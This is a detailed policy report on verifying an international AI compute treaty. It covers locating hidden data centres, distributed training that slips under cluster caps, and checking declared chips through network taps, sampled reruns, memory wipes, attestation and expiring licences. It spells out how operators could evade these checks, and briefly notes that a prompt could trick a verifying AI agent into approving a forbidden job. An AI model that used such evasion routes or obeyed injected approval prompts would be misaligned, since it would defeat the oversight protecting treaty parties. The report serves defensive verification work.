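A registry can show that chips are missing, but a verifier must still find the building that houses them. Epoch AI has traced about 78 per cent of the world's AI compute to an owner, but its catalogue of large data centres, which records their locations, covers only 15 per cent, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The catalogue includes only sites that public sources can confirm. A government with spies and legal powers would do better, but identifying an owner is clearly much easier than finding a building.

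Most search methods detect signs of a running data centre, such as heat, electricity use, paperwork and staff. These signs are weaker at smaller sites, and a small enough data centre looks like a hospital or a supermarket by these measures.

### What satellites can see

Epoch AI uses public information to search for American data centres. It first looks for sites in news reports, rumours and existing databases, then studies satellite images, permits and company statements about them, as its *Methodology* explains. It told 404 Media, in *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*, that it will miss some obscure sites at the first step, and that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of AI compute. A verifier looking for a deliberately hidden site has to start without a news report to point to it.

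The machines on the roof and in the yard are usually the most useful things in an image. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the size of the cooling equipment indicates how much power the building uses. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* estimates that a site in Chester, Virginia, has a capacity of 82 megawatts and 88,000 H100-equivalents. It judges that one building there is operating because the moving fans on its cooling towers left coloured streaks in the image.

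Koopmanschap and Barten work out how this evidence weakens as a site gets smaller. Ten thousand H100s need about 10 megawatts and fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Removing that much heat takes tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

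| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Training compute in a year, at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, odd on a small building | 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

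The main empirical support comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts). Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many sites he tested, so the perfect score for large sites could rest on many examples or just a few. Four misses are also too few to show exactly where detection fails, especially as the sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts.

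A search programme has to reject other buildings as well as find data centres. If a classifier wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, it would produce a thousand false leads in a country with a million large buildings. Inspectors could visit them all only if the government let them in.

Cooling equipment isn't a universal sign of a data centre either. Amazon's New Carlisle site for Anthropic has 818,000 H100-equivalents and draws about a gigawatt, yet Epoch AI notes that, like many Amazon data centres, it cools with outside air and has no external cooling plant. A site that size is too big to overlook, but a program trained to look for chillers might miss a 20-megawatt building with the same design.

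Satellites that measure heat can help establish whether a building is in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range while other buildings warm and cool, because its chips run day and night. DataCentreNews UK reports that SatVu, a company that sells thermal images, says it can distinguish details 3.5 metres across and that a future group of satellites could pass over a site up to 20 times a day. But factories also give off steady heat, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures, including from the side, but these still show only the outside of the building, and a government can close its airspace.

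Satellite images are therefore best for deciding where to look more closely. Wasil and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses them to check what governments say about their nuclear sites and to plan inspections. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends using them in a similar way in future AI agreements, as one independent check among several.

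### Electricity, permits and purchases

Electricity records show how a customer's demand changes over the day. An office uses much more power in the afternoon than at night, while a data centre draws almost the same amount day and night. An electricity company will certainly know any customer that draws 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and chemical plants have the same flat demand as data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate, probably too low, of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. They also cite an American count of 137 cryptocurrency mines, some with capacities of up to 500 megawatts. Investigators could work through a list of that length.

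Including smaller sites makes the list much longer. At one megawatt, the estimates range from about 1,300 to 30,000 data centres. Hospitals and cold-storage warehouses also look similar at that size. At 100 kilowatts, the United States alone has millions of comparable electricity customers.

A foreign verifier would also need the electricity company's cooperation, so these records are mainly useful to a government searching its own territory. They don't cover a site that generates its own power. Private power plants may become normal at data centres, in which case having one wouldn't be suspicious.

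Permits can reveal sites that owners haven't publicised. Data centres usually keep diesel generators in case the grid fails, and in the United States these need permits. Business Insider found 1,240 sites by collecting generator permits from every state and matching the applicants to their parent companies, according to *American Data Centers* (2025), a blog post that analyses the data. This is a cheap way to find commercial data centres, but it won't find a site that a government wants to hide, because the government can keep the permit secret or not require one.

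*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, notes that data centres contain many specialised components besides AI chips, so documents from the suppliers of those components could also reveal a hidden site. The same group suggests comparing data centres with their building plans, as nuclear inspectors do with the facilities they monitor. This could reveal an undeclared cluster in a concealed room at a declared site.

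Chip purchases are less conspicuous for smaller clusters. At roughly $30,000 a chip, 10,000 H100s cost $300 million and a hundred cost $3 million. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) considers it easy to detect a private company in a market economy spending hundreds of millions of dollars. A state can hide that much in a military budget, and $3 million would attract little attention anywhere.

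### Signals, vibrations and underwater sites

Intercepting communications adds little to the search for a single site, because the distinctive traffic of a training run passes between chips inside the building. A dataset coming in or a saved model going out might provide a clue, but Koopmanschap and Barten think an operator who is trying to hide could eliminate it. Unlike the signal from cooling equipment, this one is weak even at a very large site.

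Other sensors can pick up vibrations from compressors and fans, or electromagnetic emissions from the computers. They have to be near the site, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a whole country. They could be particularly helpful with underground data centres, which satellites can't see. Scher and Thiergart add that agencies already have ways to detect underground construction.

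In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. It would draw 150 to 200 megawatts, but in most open coastal water its heat would warm the surface by less than the natural variation. Its transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz. A floating microphone could probably detect the hum from 5 to 20 kilometres away, so it would usually have to be inside the other country's territorial waters. Ships and wind farms make the same sound, so investigators would still need a sonar image to identify the source.

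Building an undersea data centre would be much harder to hide than running one. The world has about 60 ships that can lay submarine cables, and perhaps only 20 to 30 can lay the right kind of power cable. Satellites can track these ships and watch the shipyards that could make the pressure vessels. Large clusters also often need repairs. Meta's cluster of 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B, about one every three hours. Technicians can't easily replace a cable on the seabed, so the operator would need a lot of spare equipment or frequent visits by ship.

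Teague and colleagues conclude that a government wanting to hide a data centre would more likely put it underground or disguise it as an ordinary factory. Either might be easier to find once it was running, but building it would attract less attention and technicians could walk in.

### People who know about the site

Staff can reveal a site however well the building is disguised. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five include whistleblower protection, four include interviews or other human intelligence, and two include monitoring where AI researchers work. An interviewer could ask a technician where the servers he installed last year went. If several specialists in large training runs left their jobs and didn't reappear elsewhere, that would also be worth investigating.

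These methods need no new hardware and work for chips already in use. But small sites employ few people, and a small team can run even a large cluster inside one secure facility. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private developers but weak against states, because one country's programme can't easily reach people who work on another country's secret project. Interviews face the same difficulty if the witness's own government arranges them.

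### Which caps can the search support?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a search would find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody tried to hide them. They warn that this limit rests on a single analysis, by Clymer, which used public information. Intelligence agencies might find smaller sites. Deliberate concealment could still hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

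If concealment fails and the largest site to escape the search has 10,000 H100s, that site would take about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. A verifier could therefore enforce a cap at that level even if the search took a couple of years. With a cap of 10²⁶, the verifier would have to search the whole country every few months. No plausible satellite search could enforce a cap of 10²⁵ or lower, because the site would reach it within a month.

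If a country could hide 100,000 H100s, it could reach each cap in a tenth of the time, and could exceed even a cap of 10²⁷ within ten months. The case for relying on satellites thus depends on whether a state can hide a load of about 100 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten describe active concealment as under-investigated, so a cautious verifier shouldn't assume it would fail.

The 10-megawatt limit is also a limit on power, not computation. If new chips did twice as much computation per watt, a site just below the limit would reach any compute threshold in half the time.

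### Training across many small sites

A developer could also spread its chips across small sites instead of building a large one. The draft treaty forbids this, since it treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster. But a verifier who found one small site might not be able to prove that it belonged to a larger group.

Ordinary training requires very fast cables because the chips exchange corrections after every step. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, lets them do so much less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different data for a number of steps, then sends the changes in its parameters. The system averages these changes, updates the shared model and sends it back to the sites. Exchanging updates every 20 steps instead of every step cuts the data sent to about a twentieth, and compression can reduce it further.

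A newer version, Decoupled DiLoCo, no longer makes every site wait for the slowest. It is designed to keep very large training runs going when equipment fails, so companies have good commercial reasons to improve it. In simulations by a team at Google (*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, 2026), dividing 2.4 million chips into 16 independent groups raised the share of time spent on useful work from 40 to 86 per cent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the method was used to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and that the model was as good as one trained in a single data centre.

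Those were presumably well-equipped sites. Rahman, who works at MIRI, asks what a developer could do with sites that each have a 100-megabit internet connection and stay below the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. He allows up to two years for training. Under current conditions, he calculates a practical maximum of about four and a half months, because a competitor could start later with better chips and methods and still finish first. A longer run could be worthwhile under a treaty that slowed progress.

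His simulator estimates how much of the computation is useful:

useful compute = operations performed × efficiency of distribution × model-size factor

Efficiency falls mainly because the copies of the model diverge between updates, and averaging them wastes some of what each has learned. The model-size factor reflects the limited memory at each site, which forces the developer to train a smaller model for longer than is ideal. In the example at 10²⁵ FLOP, efficiency is 0.37 and the model-size factor is 0.63. The sites must perform about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations to match a run of 10²⁵ in one data centre, and the resulting model is only as good as one of ideal size trained with 6.4 × 10²⁴.

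| Equivalent run in one data centre (FLOP) | Small sites | Hardware cost | Useful compute after both losses (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ (DeepSeek-V3) | 7 | $6.3 million | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

At 10²⁵ FLOP, dividing the run among very small sites costs about three times as much as using a single cluster, which a determined developer could afford. Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ multiplies the cost by more than 120, while useful compute only about triples. Very small sites are therefore a serious threat to a cap of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP, but a very inefficient way to break a higher one. However, Rahman finds that costs increase much less with larger sites, so a rule that left clusters of 1,000 chips unregistered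 would lose most of the protection that high costs provide.

These figures are extrapolations. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the draft treaty's cap. The main efficiency estimates come from experiments with no more than 16 copies of a model, and the simulator extends them to as many as 250 times that number. Rahman is confident distributed training can cross the thresholds in current laws and proposals, but says the exact numbers are very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP. He also assumes the developer has enough good training data, which may not be true for the largest runs.

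### A memory limit for each site

The draft treaty originally defined a small cluster only by its computing speed. Some older chips are slow but have a lot of memory, so a site could stay below the speed limit and still hold a large model. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) calls this a loophole and adds a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. A cluster that exceeds either limit has to register.

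Rahman estimates that the change reduces the largest model a site can hold from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. To train a model of the same quality, the developer would need roughly five times as many sites. The cost of a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would rise by about half, to perhaps $46 million. MIRI's earlier summary of the work said the limit would nearly double the cost. An extra $15 million wouldn't deter a government. The greater benefit is that more sites require more leases, deliveries and technicians, any of which could lead investigators to the other sites. Workstations and standard eight-chip servers would stay below the limit, so most researchers wouldn't notice it.

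MIRI argues that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites and that someone would surely reveal it. This argument is persuasive for a frontier training run, but much less so for one near the treaty's cap. Rahman's example of a 10²⁴ FLOP run uses two sites with 16 H100s each, and the new limit doesn't affect it because each site has exactly the permitted amount of memory. A few trusted people could operate both sites. The run might take most of two years, which would give investigators time, but they would have very little to look for.

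Internet monitoring is unlikely to help. Rahman calculates that a site taking part in a training run above 10²⁵ FLOP would need less than 40 megabits per second, below the average upload speed of an American home connection, and encryption would hide the contents. He recommends chip registries with location checks instead, which he rates as highly effective against private developers and moderately effective against states. He rates short-notice inspections as moderately effective against both. Finding one site might expose others, but training that uses newer methods can continue after losing some sites, so he advises inspecting all suspected sites at the same time.

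*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training continues to scale, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. On Rahman's figures, a distributed run of 10²⁵ FLOP could already escape a search from the air, because it needs a network of only 544 H100-equivalents. The verifier would then have to rely on the registry. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs 32 H100-equivalents, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 75,000.

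## Checking declared chips by power, network traffic and reruns

After inspectors find a cluster and count its chips, they still need to know what the chips compute. Suppose a company declares 100,000 H100s and says it uses them only to serve customers. A verifier can test this claim with equipment outside the chips. Power and data traffic meters are cheap, but their readings can be ambiguous. The verifier can get better evidence by recording the data that enters and leaves the cluster, then rerunning a random sample of the work to check whether the declared model produced the recorded results.

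### What power and traffic reveal

The chips in a large training run exchange corrections to the model after every step, so the cluster's power draw tends to rise and fall with the steps, day and night, until the run ends. Chips that serve customers get busy at different times because requests arrive independently, and their total load follows the number of people using the service. A chip generating an answer one token at a time also spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so it often draws less power than a chip in training.

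A company that processes its customers' documents in bulk overnight will have a high, steady power draw without training anything, and a company that is training could add pauses or pointless work to hide the rhythm of training in its power use. Power readings are better for catching simpler lies, such as a claim that chips are idle when they are drawing ten megawatts.

Software can combine power with other measurements. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, describes a demonstration in which an AI agent uses a chip's power draw, utilisation, memory use, clock speed and temperature to classify a job as training or inference and estimate the size of the model. Several of these readings come from the prover's own equipment, and a classifier that sorts honest jobs correctly may still fail on disguised ones. The developers of *Fides*,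 an open-source test bed for checking inference, say their own classifier isn't robust against an adversary and point to an open competition on the problem.

Traffic between groups of chips differs much more between training and inference than power does. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate the difference for DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion parameters. In each training step, each copy of the model sends and receives a correction for every parameter. At two bytes per correction, that is 1.34 terabytes in each direction. If a step takes ten seconds, traffic in both directions averages about 270 gigabytes per second in total. During inference, a group of 72 chips might handle 10,000 tokens per chip per second. At two bytes per token, the group needs about 1.4 megabytes per second, less than a hundred-thousandth as much.

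Sarbakysh and Moskvin also measured the traffic between two machines, each with two Nvidia A100 chips:

| Job | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Further training of two small language models | 2 to 3 GB/s on average |
| Training with DiLoCo, with an exchange every 500 steps | Bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s, with almost nothing in between |
| Generating images | Bursts of up to about 700 kB/s |
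| Answering text requests | About 10 kB/s on average |

DiLoCo, the method for training across distant sites, cut total network traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts of traffic still stood out clearly. The experiment was very small and didn't cover other uses of AI chips, such as weather simulation, or the trial runs that take up much of an AI company's compute.

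Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because most of the work is inference. Chips that generate practice attempts send out text and occasionally receive a new version of the model, so their traffic looks much like that of chips serving customers a regularly updated product. The training itself could take place on a much smaller group of chips, perhaps at an undeclared site. Another technique, LoRA, trains only a small set of added parameters, which also reduces traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether limits on traffic would stop either technique.

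### Bandwidth limits and their cost

A verifier can also restrict network traffic so that large training runs become impractical. The operator divides its chips into groups, each large enough to hold the model it serves, and the verifier limits the speed of the connections between groups. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of about 1 MB/s for their test cluster. Ordinary training sends a full set of corrections every few seconds. For Llama 3.1 405B, one set is 810 gigabytes and would take more than nine days to send at that speed.

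DiLoCo makes the limit less secure. If a developer using it exchanged updates only every 500 steps, and each step took ten seconds, the chips would compute for 1.4 hours and then wait nine days. If the developer could also compress each update to a hundredth of its size, the wait would fall to a little over two hours. Training would then take less than three times as long as without the limit, whereas Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect a reasonable limit to slow it by about a factor of 100. It isn't clear that a frontier model would still learn well from such infrequent and heavily compressed updates. A verifier who relied on the limit would have to follow research on distributed training and lower the limit as methods improved.

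Text services stay well below a limit of 1 MB/s, but image generation came close to it in the experiment at only one request every two seconds, so a faster machine might exceed it. Loading a model is a bigger problem. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in the experiment takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and would take 39 hours to load at the permitted speed. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing occasional bursts, or loading models through a server that the verifier trusts and that first checks whether the model is permitted. The server would also help with reinforcement learning, where each new version of the model would need approval before it reached the chips.

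Operators would also have to keep each request within one group. Many now store the intermediate results of a conversation and move them between machines to avoid repeating work, a practice the experiment didn't include. Research that needs many connected chips would have to move to another cluster, where the verifier could monitor it more closely.

The simplest version is software that monitors and limits traffic, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate would take an engineering team a couple of person-weeks to install. The verifier would learn how much data moves but not what it contains, so the company would reveal few secrets. But the software runs on the company's own machines, and an average programmer could falsify its reports. It also takes a reading only every 15 seconds, so short bursts could go unnoticed until the hourly total set off an alarm. This version could serve as an early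 phase within one country, with a company that has agreed to cooperate. Rival governments would need the limit to be built into hardware that both could check.

Even a secure limit gives the verifier only indirect evidence, because the operator can still do anything that fits inside one group. To find out which model ran and what it did, the verifier has to examine the work itself.

### Shavit's scheme

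The idea of checking training by rerunning parts of it goes back to a scheme Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. In his scheme, firmware on each AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model parameters in the chip's memory, which an inspector can retrieve later. The developer keeps a record of each training run, detailed enough to show how the run produced those parameters. The verifier monitors the chip supply chain so that nobody can build up a large stock of untracked chips.

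An inspector who retrieves a snapshot asks the developer for a record of the training run that produced it, including the code, the data in the order the model received it, and copies of the model from different points in the run. The verifier takes one copy, trains it on the recorded data for a short stretch, and checks whether the result matches the next copy. A match supports the developer's account of the run, and the verifier can then work out how much compute the run took. This method is a variant of proof of learning.

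The scheme protects the developer's model and data, and it doesn't restrict consumer devices. Its main weakness when used between hostile states is the firmware. The prover has physical control of the chips and might tamper with the snapshots, and a Chinese inspector has little reason to trust firmware from an American company. Later designs move the recording equipment from the chip to the cables.

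### Rerunning work from a network tap

Cankaya has designed such a system for the United States and China, on the assumption that each government works with its own companies to deceive or spy on the other. The system would fit existing data centres and, in principle, use parts already on the market. For a cluster that serves customers, it works as follows:

1. The operator puts a group of chips, perhaps a few hundred, inside a guarded boundary. Every data cable that crosses the boundary passes through a network tap.
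2. The tap computes a hash of each batch of data. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the data, and nobody can work backwards from it to recover the data. The verifier receives only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data.
3. The operator lists which hashes belong to which job. It also records the model, software and settings needed to rerun the job.
4. Later, the verifier chooses some hashes at random.
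5. The operator copies the matching data into a sealed group of computers inside its own data centre. These computers hash the data again to confirm that the operator hasn't changed it.
6. The computers run the declared model on the recorded inputs and compare the outputs with the recorded ones. They also check that the model is on an approved list.
7. The verifier receives a short verdict, which by default contains little more than the hashes it asked about.

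Suppose the operator says that a batch of hashes covers a customer's question and the chatbot's reply. If the chips were actually sending corrections for a training run, rerunning the approved model on the question couldn't reproduce those bytes. If they were running an unapproved model, its reply would usually differ from the approved model's. The operator also fails the check if it can't supply data that matches the hashes.

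Reinforcement learning is harder to check because an approved model could have produced the practice attempts. The rerun would then match, so software has to read the exchange and judge its purpose. Cankaya suggests using AI agents for this, but someone could write a prompt that tricks the agent into approving a forbidden job. Checking every model that enters the boundary would be a second safeguard.

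The problem is hardest when the operator and the verifier can't agree on a chip to trust. Cankaya recommends that researchers give chips that both sides trust a low priority. He writes that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build mutually trusted electronics and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

Each side therefore uses its own equipment to check the other's. The verifier's tap sends its hashes along an optical fibre, and a splitter gives the operator an identical copy of the signal. The operator computes the same hashes from its own copy of the data and confirms that the tap has sent nothing else. Before the signal leaves the site, the operator converts it from light to electricity and back, which removes anything hidden in the light. The verifier gets a copy of the result to check that the hashes haven't changed. Both sides have to inspect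 the splitters, but these can be as simple as strands of glass fused together.

The reruns use at least three sets of computers from different suppliers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All the sets must agree before they release a verdict. Each party can use ordinary AI chips for the heavy computation, managed by a small, simple processor that it trusts. The processor gives the chips the inputs but not the operator's claimed answer, so a compromised chip can't copy it.

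Checking a permitted training run takes more equipment. Groups of chips pass corrections to each other during training, so the boundary has to enclose the whole training cluster, or the taps have to record traffic on the fast connections inside it. Cankaya thinks this traffic is so heavy that the taps would probably have to sample it.

### How many segments must the verifier rerun?

The verifier can't afford to rerun everything, but a random sample is enough to catch cheating on a large scale. The calculation is the same as for chips missing from a registry. If a share *p* of the recorded segments is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, then:

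chance of finding at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the segments are false, 300 checks find at least one with a probability of about 95 per cent. Cankaya gives the results for other samples:

| Random checks | If 1% of segments are false | If 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

On a site with 100,000 H100s, 1 per cent of the compute is 1,000 chips, which would take about four weeks to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If the verifier made 300 checks a week, it would have about a six in a million chance of missing the diversion throughout. The operator couldn't improve its odds much by using fewer chips for longer. With 100 chips, the run would take 41 weeks, and the extra checks in that time would bring the chance of escaping detection to about five in a million.

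As with missing chips, diversion is harder to detect at a larger site. If the site had a million H100s, the same diversion would have about a 30 per cent chance of escaping four weeks of checks, and the verifier would need ten times as many checks to offset the site's size. The number of checks needed therefore depends on the size of the site relative to the cap, so a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would need far fewer than a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

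These figures assume that every segment represents the same amount of computation. If one segment is a short answer and another is an hour of training, the verifier should choose segments in proportion to the compute they use. Otherwise a large training run could sit in a few segments that the sample would probably miss. The figures also assume that a check always detects a false segment. If a check detected one only half the time, the verifier would need about 600 checks instead of 300.

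Cheating also carries a political risk, because the verifier needs to catch only one false segment to expose it. Even a moderate chance of exposure may deter a government, but the deterrent is much weaker if the government can plausibly blame every mismatch on a faulty machine.

### Allowing for small numerical differences

An honest rerun can differ slightly from the original because computers round their results. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. AI chips do an enormous number of such additions, and the order can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip handles at once. A tiny difference may occasionally change which word the model produces, and that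 can change everything after it.

One approach allows for these differences statistically. Language models usually choose each token partly at random. If the operator records the starting number for its random-number generator, the verifier can repeat the draw and should get the same token almost every time. A few mismatches are normal, but too many suggest that a different model produced the text. A method called DiFR works in a similar way, and Cankaya notes that it can also detect whether the operator used a less precise version of the declared model that takes less compute. The verifier can feed the recorded answer through the model in one pass, which is much faster than generating it again token by token.

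However, any tolerance gives a dishonest operator some freedom to alter the output and hide data in it. Cankaya would prefer to reproduce the original arithmetic exactly. He argues that the verifier can do this if it knows the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, how the operator divided the work between chips, and how many requests each chip processed together. Only the last changes during normal service, and the operator can log it as a single number. He has demonstrated the method on Qwen3 4B, a model about a hundredth the size of Llama 3.1 405B, using proof-of-concept software that he hasn't optimised for speed.

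### Work that never reaches the tap

A sample of recorded traffic can't cover computation whose results stay inside the boundary. An operator might use spare capacity to train a model and keep it in the chips' memory, sending nothing out until later. The operator would have to move the model out eventually. The tap would record a transfer over the network, but the operator might try to smuggle the model out another way.

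The verifier can compare the work in the records with the work the chips could have done. If the recorded answers account for half of a cluster's capacity but the power meter shows it was running close to full load, the operator has to explain the difference. The power reading is crude, but it is more useful when the verifier can compare it with detailed records.

Another safeguard is to wipe the memory regularly and prove that nothing survived. The verifier fills the memory with random data, leaving no room for anything else, and then asks for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. *Memory Wipes* reports early experiments by Amodo Design, which builds hardware for AI verification. A complete wipe of a GB200, a recent Nvidia system, would take about 24 hours, mostly because its disks are slow. The firm estimates that wiping one tray of the system without the disks would take 43 minutes. A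 complete wipe every week would use up a seventh of the operator's computing time. A daily wipe without the disks would use about 3 per cent, but the operator would have to keep the disks somewhere the verifier could monitor them separately.

Data might also escape by radio, sound or the power cables. Cankaya thinks holding such leaks below a few kilobits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, sending a copy of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 200 years, so such a limit should stop an operator from smuggling out a large model.

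Limiting leaks to one kilobit per second isn't enough for the computers that do the reruns, because the verifier controls some of them and they handle the operator's secrets. At that rate, about 11 megabytes could leak in a day, easily enough to describe a new algorithm. Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter. These computers might fill only three racks, so guards could watch them much more closely than they could watch a whole data centre.

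### How ready is the equipment?

Engineers are already testing parts of this system. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The firm is also working on power analysis and packet hashing. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo has prototyped a bandwidth limiter that runs on separate network processors. The startup Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers so that a government-funded team can try to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures.

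*Fides* tests the logic of sampling in simulation. In its demonstration, a device runs one training step in each period that should contain only inference. The verifier had about a 46 per cent chance of detecting this in any one period, and did so in the third of 15. After ten periods, the chance of detection would exceed 99 per cent. The simulation uses artificial data, so it doesn't show whether a real tap would work in a data centre.

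Amodo Design has graded the engineering work that Plan A's monitoring system needs. *Fides* summarises the grades as four workstreams active, six not started, seven not on track and one uncertain. These add up to 18, but *Fides* says there are only 17 workstreams, so the tally contains an error or counts one twice. Either way, most of the work has not begun or has fallen behind. Friedman says Plan A's own assessment lists physical inspection, protection against leaks, reliable reporting and large-scale monitoring among the areas that are not started or not on track. The one or two years that Plan A's supporters allow for preparing the equipment therefore look optimistic unless funding and staff increase soon.

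Taps between a data centre and the outside world should be the easiest part to install. Cankaya argues in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers can retrofit them to any AI data centre. The cost depends on how much other data crosses the boundary, such as file transfers and remote logins by technicians. His estimate assumes that the total is at most about 100 times the customers' requests and answers. The operator must also be able to explain these other transfers, because the verifier can't rerun some of them, such as a technician's typing.

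Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose tapping every wire that carries information into or out of the cluster. Their design also includes a filter that removes hidden messages from the timing and addressing of the data. The most advanced filter so far is a programmable switch built at Rice University. A treaty would probably need one with its functions fixed in hardware, so that nobody could reprogram it. Cankaya says nobody has built such a filter yet.

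Tapping the connections inside a training cluster is harder, and Cankaya leaves open whether anyone could install the taps quickly, at scale and at a realistic cost. These connections carry so much data that even splitting the light may weaken the signal too much for the chips to communicate reliably. Amodo Design is testing whether simple splitters work. If they don't, verifiers may be able to check clusters that only serve customers long before they can check permitted training runs in the same detail.

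## Checking declared chips with on-chip controls and cryptographic proofs

A function built into the chip could make it unnecessary to tap the fast connections inside a training cluster, because the chip already handles the data they carry. On-chip mechanisms could report what software a chip runs, stop it when a licence expires, or count the operations that go into a model. But the prover physically possesses the chip, and the company that made it may be under a rival government's authority. A cryptographic proof doesn't require a trusted chip, but it establishes much less about training.

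### Signed reports from the chip

Attestation is a signed report from a chip about its own state. It uses the same kind of signed reply as a location check, but the reply also describes the chip's software:

1. When the chip starts, a secure area inside it computes a hash of the firmware.
2. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the hash and its security settings, using the private key that the manufacturer gave it.
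3. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved firmware's.

Confidential computing combines attestation with encryption, so even the data centre's staff can't read a customer's data while the chip processes it. Companies already use attestation commercially. For example, Google's Private AI Compute gives a server credentials only after the server's attestation report passes a check, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*.

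The H100 can already sign reports, so a verifier could start with existing chips. But a report identifies the software, not what the owner does with it. The same approved program could train a small model for a day or a forbidden one for a month, and the verifier couldn't tell which unless the program also kept a reliable log of its operations. Large training runs use thousands of GPUs, and Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) found in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that confidential computing didn't yet cover jobs spread across several GPUs, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

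Both sides have to trust the manufacturer. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation shifts trust to the vendor's keys and firmware, and to the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from clues such as timing. noze adds that Nvidia's stated protection for the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks. That exclusion is reasonable for a bank that rents chips from a cloud company it trusts to guard the building, but under a treaty the verifier suspects the building's owner.

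### Licences that run out

Offline licensing gives the verifier a way to stop a chip. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024), James Petrie designs a minimal version, building on earlier proposals:

1. The owner sends the chip's identification number to a regulator, perhaps with its location and purpose.
2. The regulator signs a small file that allows that chip a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that time its operations.
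3. The chip checks the signature and the identification number. It also checks that the licence's serial number is higher than any it has used.
4. It records the serial number in protected memory, then runs and counts down the cycles.
5. When the count reaches zero, it stops until the owner loads another licence.

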